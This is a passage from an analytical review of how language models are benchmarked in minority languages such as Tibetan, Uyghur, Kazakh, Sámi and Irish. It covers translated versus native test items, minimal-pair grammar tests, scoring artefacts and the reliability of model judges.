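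They first compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if the order matches for as many pairs as it differs. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the order differs for about 22 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that it differs for about 100.

High agreement isn't enough, though, because a strong model tends to beat a weak one on almost any test. The group therefore asked whether the translated MMLU score adds anything to what a researcher could predict from a model's size and its score on Belebele's reading questions. They fitted two regressions for each pairing:

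baseline: native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × Belebele score

extended: native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × Belebele score + *d* × translated MMLU score

R² is the share of the variation between models that a regression explains. If R² is clearly higher in the extended regression than in the baseline, the translated test adds information.

| Native test | Language | Kendall's tau | Gain in R² | Evidence |
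|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and health licensing exams) | Swedish | 0.89 | 0.128 | robust |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | 0.024 | robust |
| INCLUDE (exams) | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 0.076 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (a broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 0.85 | 0.041 | robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.009 | marginal |
| INCLUDE (exams) | Estonian | 0.72 | 0.059 | marginal |
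| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | Swedish | 0.51 | 0.035 | null |

Thellmann and colleagues call a result robust if it passes three checks. The gain has to be statistically significant, the 95% interval for *d* has to exclude zero, and *d* has to stay positive and significant when they leave out any one of 17 model families. They call it marginal if it passes the first check but fails another. The Danish result, for example, loses significance when they leave out the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. The gain for SwedishFacts wasn't significant (*p* = 0.242).

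The gains in R² can't be compared directly, because the baselines differ. Size and Belebele already explain 95.4% of the variation on the Estonian school exams, which leaves at most 0.046 to gain. The translated MMLU added 0.024, about half of that. The gain on SwedishFacts was larger, but size and Belebele explain only about 35% of the variation there, an estimate calculated from the reported *p*-value.

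Because Belebele is itself a translated test, a small gain means only that translated MMLU adds little to another translated test. Translated tests may still help predict native performance. On the Estonian exams, scores on a translated reading test and model size were together almost enough to predict the native score.

The group's explanation is that a translated test works best when it covers the same subjects as the native one. MMLU overlaps heavily with Swedish medical licensing exams but not with questions about Swedish celebrities. The share of local questions alone doesn't determine how well a translated test works, however. Annotators judged that 75 of 100 sampled Norwegian items needed cultural or regional knowledge, and the Norwegian result was still robust.

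SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven native tests that makes models write the answer instead of choosing it. The low agreement could come from the Swedish content, the open format, or both. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help separate these two causes. If its ranking of models moved much closer to that of translated MMLU, the format would be the main reason for the low agreement.

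### Local questions in the same format

MultiLoKo offers a partial answer, because its local and translated questions have the same open format. Hupkes and Bogoychev took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of the 31 languages and had annotators remove those on subjects known around the world. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the remaining pages. Other annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one to find errors and ambiguities. Translators put the non-English questions into English and the English ones into the other 30 languages.

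Replacing local questions with translated English ones changed individual scores by up to 22 points. Each score rests on 250 questions, so chance could produce a gap of about 12 points among the 330 combinations of model and language, but is very unlikely to produce one of 22. When scores were averaged over the models, the translated questions lowered them by up to 15 points in some languages and raised them by up to 8 in others. The order of the languages by difficulty was similar but not identical for the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

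The translated questions also differ from the native ones in ways other than translationese. They are about subjects familiar to English speakers, and different people wrote them, so they may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to language. The gaps also nearly cancel out across languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average changed by only 0.4 points, which could easily suggest, wrongly, that translation made no difference.

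The ranking of the models stayed the same, which suggests that local content alone does not necessarily change a ranking. The open format may therefore explain a good part of the SwedishFacts result. This evidence is inconclusive because the eleven models varied widely in ability, and because both halves of MultiLoKo test factual recall, while MMLU also tests academic reasoning.

MultiLoKo provides more direct evidence that an open format can distort scores. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, which has had no training in following instructions, averaged 19.7% on the benchmark, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 2.5%. Lost factual knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Unlike the base version, the instruction-trained version got no solved examples in the prompt, so it probably often gave its answers in a form that the scoring program rejected.

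### Training on translated text

Many models are trained partly on translated text, which could give them an advantage on translated tests. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiSynt/MT* by training small models of the same design from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Some were trained on native web text and others on high-quality English web text machine-translated into the same languages.

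Models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher than models trained on native text on standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Many of these tests were themselves translated from English. The translated-text models matched the final score of the native-text models after only 28 billion tokens. From these results alone, a researcher would conclude that translated text is the better training material.

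The Norwegian results were the opposite. On a test of completing Norwegian idioms, and on the same broadcaster's quizzes that Thellmann and colleagues used, the models trained on native text led at every stage of training. This held in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian. For idioms, the explanation is fairly clear. A translator working from English has little reason to use a Norwegian saying with no English equivalent, so such sayings rarely appear in translated training text.

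Switching between translated and native test items can therefore change which training text appears better. This is the strongest reason for developers of minority-language models to include native items. A team that used only translated tests might replace native training text with translations and not notice that the model had become worse at everyday idioms.

The higher scores on standard tests may come entirely from better source material rather than from translation itself, as Idahl and colleagues acknowledge. The English text came from a carefully filtered collection, while the native text was ordinary web text. They also trained each model only once, at about two billion parameters. The Norwegian results didn't all favour native text, since the models trained on translations did better late in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and science.

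The group used three translation systems of clearly different quality, but in Swedish the resulting models had nearly the same multiple-choice scores. When the models wrote their own continuations of sentences in five languages, a model judge preferred those trained on better translations. It also rated all of them at least as fluent as a model trained on native text. Human readers, however, preferred the native-text models in five of six languages. They made few judgments, only 20 in Spanish and 243 in Swedish, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the model judge alone.

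### Turning native tasks into new tests

Writing native questions takes many skilled people, and small languages may not have enough of them. Keinan and Tsarfaty tried to avoid most of that work in Hebrew by converting existing native datasets into an inference test. The model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

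The conversion works differently for each label. If a dataset has a passage, a question and the right answer, a language model makes an entailment pair by combining the question and answer into a statement that follows from the passage. For example, if the passage says that a library in Haifa opened in 1990, "When did the library open?" and "1990" become "The library opened in 1990." To make a contradiction, a program changes a detail, such as the year, and a language model discards edits that don't contradict the passage. For a neutral pair, the program takes a similar statement based on a different document.

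This produced 173,460 pairs from five datasets of questions, summaries and paraphrases. Two Hebrew speakers labelled 315 of the test pairs without seeing the automatic labels, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 83% and 89% of cases. The automatic labels are therefore good but far from perfect, and a model that scored above 90% might partly be learning patterns specific to the labelling program.

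Keinan and Tsarfaty also compared their test with HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of an English inference test. They trained six generative models on 15,000 translated pairs and tested them on the native ones. The three weakest models improved, but the scores of the three strongest fell by 0.26 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those three models labelled 2% to 3% of the neutral pairs as contradictions before the training and 59% to 75% afterwards.

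Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that translated and native data can't reliably replace each other. The result is real, but translation may have little to do with it. Suppose the premise is "The mayor opened a library in Haifa" and the hypothesis, taken from another article, is "The mayor opened a school in Eilat." The pair is neutral if the sentences describe different events and a contradiction if they describe the same one. The program labels it neutral, while the people who wrote the English pairs may have assumed a single event. The models could have learned that assumption from HebNLI even if its Hebrew had no effect on them.

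Results from a second translated test support this reading. Training on LCHAIM, also translated from English, slightly lowered the models' average score on HebNLI. Training on one inference test evidently does not always raise scores on another, even when both are translations. The Hebrew experiment is therefore better evidence that the conversion method works than that translationese distorts scores.

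MiLiC-Eval's news articles would suit this method because a headline's claim should normally follow from the article. A native speaker, or a language model that can reliably judge sentences in the minority language, would have to check the contradictions.

### Choosing how to collect the items

Machine translation is easiest to justify for quickly comparing models in languages that translation software handles well. In MultiLoKo, it preserved the ranking of the models much better than the difficulty of the languages. For a minority language, machine translation also saves little money relative to its risk, since the human translations in MiLiC-Eval cost so little.

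Human translation is the best way to separate a model's grasp of a language from its other skills, as in MiLiC-Eval's mathematics task. It works for arithmetic, which is equally relevant in Beijing and Kashgar, but less well for law, history or school science, where the translated question may be about another country. The translators also have to do the work themselves, and the Icelandic Belebele suggests that developers should check that they did.

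Only native items can test whether a model knows local idioms and facts, or understands the way people actually write. But these items differ between languages, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Translating native questions into other languages removes much of that drawback. Hupkes and Bogoychev had the local questions translated into English. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher on them in the local languages than in English, so it evidently stored some local facts that it couldn't retrieve when asked in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 24 points, but chat models often answered the English questions in the wrong form, which may have inflated the gap.

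The same design would suit the four languages in MiLiC-Eval. For example, Tibetan speakers could write 250 questions about life in Tibetan areas and translate them into Chinese. If a model answered the Chinese versions correctly but failed on the Tibetan originals, the problem would be its poor Tibetan, not missing knowledge. If it failed on both, improving its Tibetan alone wouldn't help, and its developers would need to find more text about Tibetan life in any language.

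## Direct tests of grammar with sentence pairs

MiLiC-Eval infers a model's grasp of syntax from the headlines and translations the model writes, which also depend on vocabulary and script. Minimal pairs test grammar more directly. Each pair contains two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and only one is correct. The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't have to follow an instruction or write anything. Random guessing would score 50%.

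The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, one after another. Take "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here." The first five words are identical, so only the last two affect the comparison. With invented figures:

correct: 0.06 (are) × 0.010 (here) = 0.00060

incorrect: 0.02 (is) × 0.012 (here) = 0.00024

The correct sentence is 2.5 times as probable, so the model passes. If the singular "cabinet" just before the verb had raised the probability of "is" to 0.08, the second product would be 0.00096 and the model would fail.

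The two sentences have to match in meaning because probability depends on content as well as grammar. "The glaciologist sold her harpsichord" is correct but very unlikely, and a model may well assign a higher probability to "The man are here". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap considerably, even though the same models almost always write grammatically. Pairs that aren't closely matched can therefore make a model's grammar look worse than it is.

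### Making pairs from annotated text

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) contains about 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages, generated automatically from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the grammatical role of each word. A program finds a verb and its subject noun, looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender, and swaps it in. For example, it changes "The boys walk" to "The boys walks."

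The swap is useful only if the new sentence is ungrammatical. In Turkish, *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* ("the boys are walking") has a plural verb, but *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular verb, is also correct and more common. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in the annotated text. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural in 98.9% of cases in Dutch and 16.1% in Turkish. The program drops a type of pair if the share is clearly below 90%. It keeps the type if there is too little text to tell, so faulty pairs are most likely to remain in the languages with the least annotated text.

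Of the four languages in MiLiC-Eval, MultiBLiMP covers only Kazakh and Uyghur. More annotated text wouldn't add Mongolian, because Mongolian verbs don't change with their subject. The Kazakh pairs are in Cyrillic. MultiBLiMP mentions converting Uyghur from Arabic to Latin letters to make its sources match, so the Uyghur scores may not apply to the Arabic script that Uyghurs in China use.

Agreement is also a small part of grammar. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test for Tatar, points out that MultiBLiMP omits Tatar and tests only one phenomenon in the closely related languages it covers, including Kazakh. A model could score 100% on the Kazakh test and still choose the wrong case endings or combine clauses incorrectly.

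Sentences from real texts aren't always good examples of a language either. Tatar journalism and official prose often follow Russian patterns, so people checked the sentence meant to be correct in each *TatBLiMP* pair. A fully automatic program would accept Russian-sounding sentences as correct Tatar.

### Scores in large and small languages

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) ran MultiBLiMP on six families of open models and grouped the languages by how much text Common Crawl has in each. The largest base (not instruction-trained) models, one from each family, scored an average of 97.9% in the seven languages with the most text, 93.9% in the next 38, 83.2% in the next 20 and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. After correction for guessing, the averages are 96%, 88%, 66% and 31%.

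The table gives some of their scores for individual languages. The last column comes from Jumelet and colleagues, who also tested Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on a single language.

| Language | Pairs | Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | Qwen 3.5, 35B | Gemma 3, 27B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,541 | 91.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.1 |
| Russian | 3,832 | 91.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 94.5 |
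| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 173 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| Uyghur | 758 | 71.9 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Sakha | 144 | 70.8 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 95.8 |
| Northern Sámi | 2,536 | 65.5 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 96.9 |
| Skolt Sámi | 263 | 78.3 | 69.6 | 70.3 | – |
| Irish | 28 | 85.7 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 92.9 |

Models score much higher in Kazakh than in Uyghur on these pairs, whereas most models in MiLiC-Eval did better in Uyghur. The pairs differ between the two languages, but script is a likely reason for the reversal, since models have seen far more Kazakh in Cyrillic, which is used here, than in the Arabic letters used in MiLiC-Eval.

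The most striking scores are for Northern Sámi. A Goldfish model with about 125 million parameters and at most a gigabyte of training text got 96.9%, so the language's agreement rules can be learned from the available text. The large models have apparently not learned them well from the tiny share of Northern Sámi in their training data. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that regional models may serve communities with little language technology better than adding their languages to large multilingual models.

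A test of verb endings is not enough to support that conclusion, because a model can pass it without being able to translate a sentence or answer a question. Goldfish models average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP across European languages, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites this as a sign that the benchmark is fairly simple.

In Skolt Sámi, which has only a few hundred speakers, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model beat the largest by almost 9 points, and small Gemma models also beat larger ones. The small models are unlikely to have learned more Skolt Sámi. More likely, they have some bias that happens to favour the right answer, such as one towards shorter words. In one published pair, for example, the right verb, *vuâlgg*, is shorter than the wrong one, *vuâlgam*. Jumelet and colleagues found a related effect, that models are more likely to fail when the tokenizer splits the correct verb into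 more tokens than the incorrect one. A model that has learned nothing about a language may therefore score well above or below 50%.

Some languages have too few pairs for a reliable score. Irish has 28, and a model that guessed would usually score between 32% and 68%, so the larger Qwen model's 60.7% is no evidence that it knows Irish. Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil, has nine pairs, and Warlpiri, an Australian language, has twelve, yet both count as much as any other language in the averages. Among the 36 languages with the least text, Gemma 3's average rose from 66.7% to 72.0% when Chen and Jumelet kept only the 12 largest test sets. Even Sakha's 144 pairs leave a lot of room for error. Gemma 3 scored 82.6% in Sakha in their study but 88.2% in the earlier one, a difference of eight pairs.

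### Probabilities and direct questions

Chen and Jumelet also tested the versions of these models that companies had trained further to follow instructions, and all six families scored lower. The largest Gemma 4 model dropped from 85.6% to 76.1%. In English, it now chose "Many details remains to be worked out" over the correct "remain". They conclude that this training damages grammatical competence, most of all in languages with little text.

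Part of the drop may come from how the test presented the sentences. The base models received plain sentences, while the instruction-trained models received the same sentences inside a chat format. When asked directly which of two sentences was correct, the instruction-trained Gemma 4 scored 82.3%, 6 points higher than its score based on probabilities, so it evidently still had much of the grammar it seemed to have lost.

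Llama 3 8B did the opposite, scoring 79.2% by probability and 57.3% when asked. Using only one of the two methods would rank these two models in the wrong order, or at least greatly misjudge the gap between them.

### Checking difficulty with a simple baseline

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests a rarer kind of grammar, the use of polarity items, with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or something similar. For example, "He doesn't smoke anymore" is correct, but "He smokes anymore" is not. To make each pair, a program finds a real sentence with a polarity item and removes or replaces whatever permits it.

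The group also ran a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of short word sequences, so it can't connect a negation with a word much further along. It averaged 63.2%, but its score varied greatly between languages.

| Language | 5-gram model | Average of 12 multilingual models |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| German | 83.4 | 98.2 |
| English | 62.3 | 98.5 |
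| Turkish | 40.7 | 94.6 |
| Persian | 34.1 | 94.8 |

The multilingual models have similar averages in Finnish and Persian, but the Persian average of 94.8% is much better evidence of grammatical ability. In Finnish, a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of short sequences, scores almost as high as the multilingual average and beats four of the twelve multilingual models (Aya-32B and all three Qwen3 models). In Persian, the 5-gram model usually gives the wrong sentence a higher score.

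Across all the languages, the multilingual models got 94.5% of pairs right when the 5-gram model had also got them right, and 87.7% when it had not. Whether the 5-gram model got a pair right predicted their errors better than any other factor Güven and colleagues examined. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.8 for the largest, so large models seem to depend less on short patterns. The group recommends n-gram baselines for every test of this kind. For a language like Skolt Sámi, which has hardly any text for counting n-grams, a researcher could at least report the score from always choosing the shorter sentence.

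BLiMPPI offers little for the smallest languages, because it generally required at least 100,000 words of annotated text per language. Even with this requirement, Indonesian has only six pairs and Hungarian 13. When speakers of 17 languages reviewed samples, 9.6% of their judgments were that a pair lacked the intended contrast. The share was 30% in English, where the altered sentence was often acceptable in another sense. All the pairs judged faulty were corrected or discarded, but most of the benchmark had no such review.

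### A test written for Irish

For a single language, people can write the pairs by hand and cover much more of the grammar. For *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025), three fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs based on grammar books, ten for each detailed rule. At least two fluent speakers reviewed each pair. The rules include word order, prepositions, numbers and changes to the first letter of a word. For example, *cailín bocht* ("poor girl") is correct and *cailín bhocht* is wrong, because *cailín* is grammatically masculine.

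Three native speakers averaged 90.1%. GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 67.1%, and the open models averaged about 51%. After correction for guessing, the speakers scored 80% and GPT-5 47%. The answer key follows the official written standard, so a speaker could lose points for choosing a form that is normal in their dialect.

The results for the open models are weaker evidence of their grammatical knowledge than they appear. McGiff and colleagues showed each model both sentences and asked it to choose A or B, instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Llama 4 Scout scored 47.2% this way, but 68.7% after seeing five solved examples. Five examples can't teach much Irish, so the model had probably failed to use what it already knew. Extra context in the prompt had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote explanations instead of a single letter, and the scoring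 program marked them wrong.

The same weakness affects the finding that further training on Irish didn't help. UCCIX, a version of Llama 2 with such training, scored 0.2 points lower than the original. If neither model could handle the A-or-B format, the test couldn't have detected an improvement in their Irish. Both models are open, so anyone could check this by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the two sentences in each of the same 1,020 pairs.

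### Recognising a form and producing it

A high score on sentence pairs doesn't guarantee correct writing. Suppose a verb has four possible endings, and a model gives the right one a probability of 40% and each wrong one 20%. It passes all three pairs that a tester could make from that verb. But if it chooses endings at random according to those probabilities, it will write the wrong one 60% of the time. Writing also requires the model to find the right verb and the rest of the sentence, which a pair supplies.

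Conversely, *M-GATE* (2026) reports that most models translate competently in languages with plenty of text but are near chance when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. They tend to accept ungrammatical sentences. Models had to judge each sentence on its own, which is harder than comparing two. A model that is writing can also avoid constructions it doesn't know well.

A model can therefore get a low syntax score in MiLiC-Eval and a high score on sentence pairs, and both can be accurate. The MiLiC-Eval score would matter more to someone who wants a model to write Kazakh headlines, while the sentence-pair score would matter more to someone trying to find out why the model writes them badly.

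Kazakh would be a good language for running both. Fixed rules can convert it between scripts, so a researcher could rewrite MultiBLiMP's 173 Kazakh pairs in Arabic letters and test an open model on both versions. Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored only 1.0 for translation into Kazakh, is an obvious candidate. If it scored well in Cyrillic but near chance in Arabic letters, its developers would know that it needed more training on text in that script rather than on Kazakh grammar.

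## Tests drawn from local exams, culture and photographs

MiLiC-Eval tests models in four minority languages, but it has no questions about the history or customs of their speakers. Li and colleagues included such questions in CMiLBench, a benchmark for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur published in July 2026. It has 24,663 items, or 8,221 per language, in 17 tasks. Six "foundation" tasks test general skills such as reading and arithmetic, six are classed as minority knowledge, and five are about safety.

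Most CMiLBench items are still translations. Seven Chinese benchmarks supplied 57% of the items, and older minority-language datasets, including MiLiC-Eval, supplied 11%. The remaining 32% came from local materials.

### From printed pages to questions

The local materials include official language exams and texts on history, folklore and traditional medicine. The group scanned them with text-recognition software made for each language, and linguists corrected the errors. The group then turned the exams into a test of 100 multiple-choice questions per language on grammar, reading and reasoning. In one Uyghur question, the model must choose the pair of sentences that use *bash* first as a noun ("head") and then as a verb ("begin").

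For questions about culture and specialist knowledge, the group gave passages to Google's Gemini, which wrote questions and answers for people to revise. The group told Gemini to use natural wording, avoid yes-or-no questions and give only answers that the passage directly supported. The specialist test has 1,500 multiple-choice questions per language on subjects such as medical prescriptions and historical governments. Another 282 questions require written answers on topics such as marriage customs or farming tools. The questions have local content, but their wording may be less natural than if native speakers had written them from scratch.

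Translation software drafted the items from Chinese benchmarks, and linguists revised them line by line. Nine experts, three per language, did all the checking for about $7 an hour. Each language had about 7,300 new or translated items, so each expert had at least 2,400 to check. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa above 0.85, where 1 means reviewers always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. They don't report how many errors the reviewers found.

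### Scores on general skills and local knowledge

The group tested 14 models, with instructions in Chinese. Gemini 3 Flash came first in both categories in every language, though it led GPT-5.1 by only half a point on the Uyghur foundation tasks. The table gives the average over the six tasks in each category.

| Model | Tibetan, foundation | Tibetan, local | Mongolian, foundation | Mongolian, local | Uyghur, foundation | Uyghur, local |
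|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 48.2 | 68.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 16.0 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 | 38.4 | 38.7 | 28.2 | 55.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 15.5 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.5 | 29.2 | 26.6 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
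| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 20.2 | 48.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 14.7 | 41.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.3 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 16.8 | 43.2 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1 | 17.6 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.6 | 14.6 | 24.5 | 11.2 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
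| Average | 44.2 | 32.1 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

The averages for local knowledge are 8 to 12 points lower than those for the foundation tasks, but guessing could account for much of the gap. Four of the foundation tasks have a short list of possible answers, and one of those has only two. A model that guessed throughout would average about 20 on the foundation tasks and about 12 on local knowledge.

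In the two-option task, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.49% in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur alike, or 193 of 304 questions in each language. The model most likely gave the same answer to every question, and that answer was correct for 193 of them.

The arithmetic scores are also doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.7% and 1.3% of the Tibetan problems, but these two models and Gemma-2-9B averaged 25% on MiLiC-Eval's Tibetan problems. The two tests differ in both their problems and their settings. Li and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens on tasks of this type, which leaves little room to work through a problem. MiLiC-Eval gave the models worked solutions and let them reason in English.

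The local category combines very different tasks too. One is translation, which uses older datasets and a different scoring scale. In another, the model chooses the best of four minority-language versions of a Chinese expression, such as a saying about having to climb a mountain to know that the ground is flat. Gemini got 97% of these right in Mongolian. On the 100 questions based on Mongolian language exams, it got only 34%, which is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing. Either Gemini is much worse at Mongolian grammar than at vocabulary, or some of the exam questions are faulty. Testing a few Mongolian speakers on the same questions could show which.

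### Whether local questions are harder

Li and colleagues report that models score 11.4 to 13.9 points lower on local knowledge than on knowledge questions translated from Chinese benchmarks. They conclude that translated tests may underestimate how hard it is to understand a minority language in real use. But the local and translated tasks also differ in format, subject and scoring.

The fairest comparison in CMiLBench is between two sets of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One comes from CMMLU, a Chinese collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the other is the local specialist test. Random guessing should score about 25% on both.

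| Questions | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, average of 14 models | 36.1 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Local, average of 14 models | 31.6 | 27.6 | 38.4 |
| Translated, Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Local, Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Translated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| Local, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 50.4 |

The average gap shrinks to between 3 and 7 points because most models score close to chance on both sets. Gemini, the only model that does well enough on the translated questions to show a large gap, has one of 14 to 29 points. In Tibetan, its score after correction for guessing falls from 76% to 38%.

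That difference could still come from how hard the questions are, since Li and colleagues give no human scores. Most Tibetans may be unable to answer a question about the ingredients of a Tibetan medicine, while the translated set includes primary-school subjects. The Chinese originals of the translated questions have also been public since 2023, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. If Tibetan speakers with a normal education scored equally well on both sets, the gap would be much better evidence that models lack local knowledge.

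The scores show no sign that Gemini gained an advantage from its role in writing the local questions. In Tibetan, Gemini led the next-best model by 12 points on the local questions and by 25 on the translated ones, which it didn't write. Its lead was also larger on the translated questions in Mongolian and Uyghur.

### Difficulty levels based on the same models

CMiLBench also sorts its items into five levels from very easy to very hard. For tasks with one right answer, the level depends on how many of the 14 models got the item right. An item is very easy if 12 or more did, and very hard if two or fewer did. Li and colleagues show that the same 14 models score lower at each harder level, and take this as evidence that the levels capture how complex the tasks are.

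The way the difficulty levels are defined largely determines these scores. A question counts as very hard if at most two of the 14 models answer it correctly, so the models' average on those questions can't exceed 14.3%. At least 12 models answer each very easy question correctly, so the average on those can't be below 85.7%.

Luck also affects the levels. Suppose all 14 models guess on a question with four options. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that two or fewer models get it right is

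0.75¹⁴ + 14 × 0.25 × 0.75¹³ + 91 × 0.25² × 0.75¹² ≈ 0.28

The question would therefore be labelled very hard 28% of the time, hard 61% of the time and medium in most of the remaining cases, even though no model understood it. A better check would set the levels using seven models and test those levels on the other seven. The levels may still be useful for models released later, which were not used to set them.

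### Models as graders

CMiLBench has 500 questions per language that require written answers, 282 about culture and 218 general requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5. For the culture questions, the criteria included factual accuracy, use of language and whether the answer showed an authentic insider's perspective.

Both judges were also among the models being tested, and a model judge may favour its own answers. In support of the grades, Li and colleagues report that human experts graded 450 of the answers, and that their grades correlated at 0.77 with the judges' grades, with little difference between languages. The two judges also agreed closely with each other (0.80) and ranked the models in exactly the same order.

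The identical rankings make strong self-preference unlikely, because two judges that each ranked themselves first would disagree. But the comparison used 7,500 answers, which would cover only five models if each answered all 1,500 questions. Identical rankings would not be surprising if those five models differed greatly in ability. The judges could also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and still agree.

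A correlation of 0.77 is good, but it partly depends on which answers were in the sample. Telling a sensible answer from nonsense is easy, and many of the answers were very poor. On the Mongolian culture questions, 12 of the 14 models averaged less than 7 out of 100. It also means little that more than 84% of the human and model grades were within one point of each other, because a judge that gave every bad answer a zero would usually be that close.

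Gemini's overall lead doesn't depend on these grades, because it was also far ahead on the exam questions. The grades matter more for the culture questions, where Claude outscored Gemini by 1 to 5 points in all three languages.

Results for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, are much less encouraging. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the correlation between model judges and native speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, which was too low to distinguish from zero. On correct use of Bashkir, the judges preferred a version of GPT-2, a model design from 2019, to the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers preferred YandexGPT.

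The two results may be compatible. A judge can often check facts in a language it writes badly, but can't easily assess whether a sentence sounds natural. CMiLBench's grades combine both, and Li and colleagues report only how well the overall grades match, so a high correlation on facts could hide a low one on language. Publishing the correlation for each criterion would show whether this happens.

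CMiLBench nevertheless did more checking than is usual. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found 650 papers on model judges in a large archive of language-technology research, but only 33 used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most relied on a single judge, and the survey found a tendency to trust its grades too much. CMiLBench avoids the most obvious of these problems by using two judges and human graders in every language.

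### Exam questions translated into Tibetan

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already translated CMMLU and a Chinese safety test, SafetyBench, into Tibetan to make *TLUE*. It has 11,528 exam questions in 67 subjects and 11,435 safety questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the translations, and two Tibetan specialists and five annotators revised them. The experts approved 29% of Claude's drafts at first, 82% after one round of revision, and all of them after a second. They approved only 12% of Google Translate's translations.

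On the exam questions, most of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 35.6%, while GPT-4o got 17.5% and GPT-3.5 got 3.4%. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a serious weakness in Tibetan, but scores so far below chance also suggest that many replies didn't contain a usable answer.

GPT-3.5, for instance, sometimes just repeated the question. GPT-4o gave a usable answer to 57% of the questions and got 30% of those right. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, also answered 57% but got 47% of them right. The models may have answered the easier questions, so the 30% and 47% could be too favourable. Still, R1's overall score of 27.5% understates how well it did on the questions it answered.

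Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed the results again. GPT-3.5 rose from 3.4% to 18.5%, and Qwen-2.5-72B from 16.5% to 28.0%. Claude, the best model without examples, fell from 35.6% to 13.6%, the lowest score of the ten models tested with them. Its score fell because it answered the five examples again together with the new question, and the scoring program couldn't identify which answer to score. A test in Tibetan therefore needs at least two prompt formats before anyone can conclude which model is best at the language.

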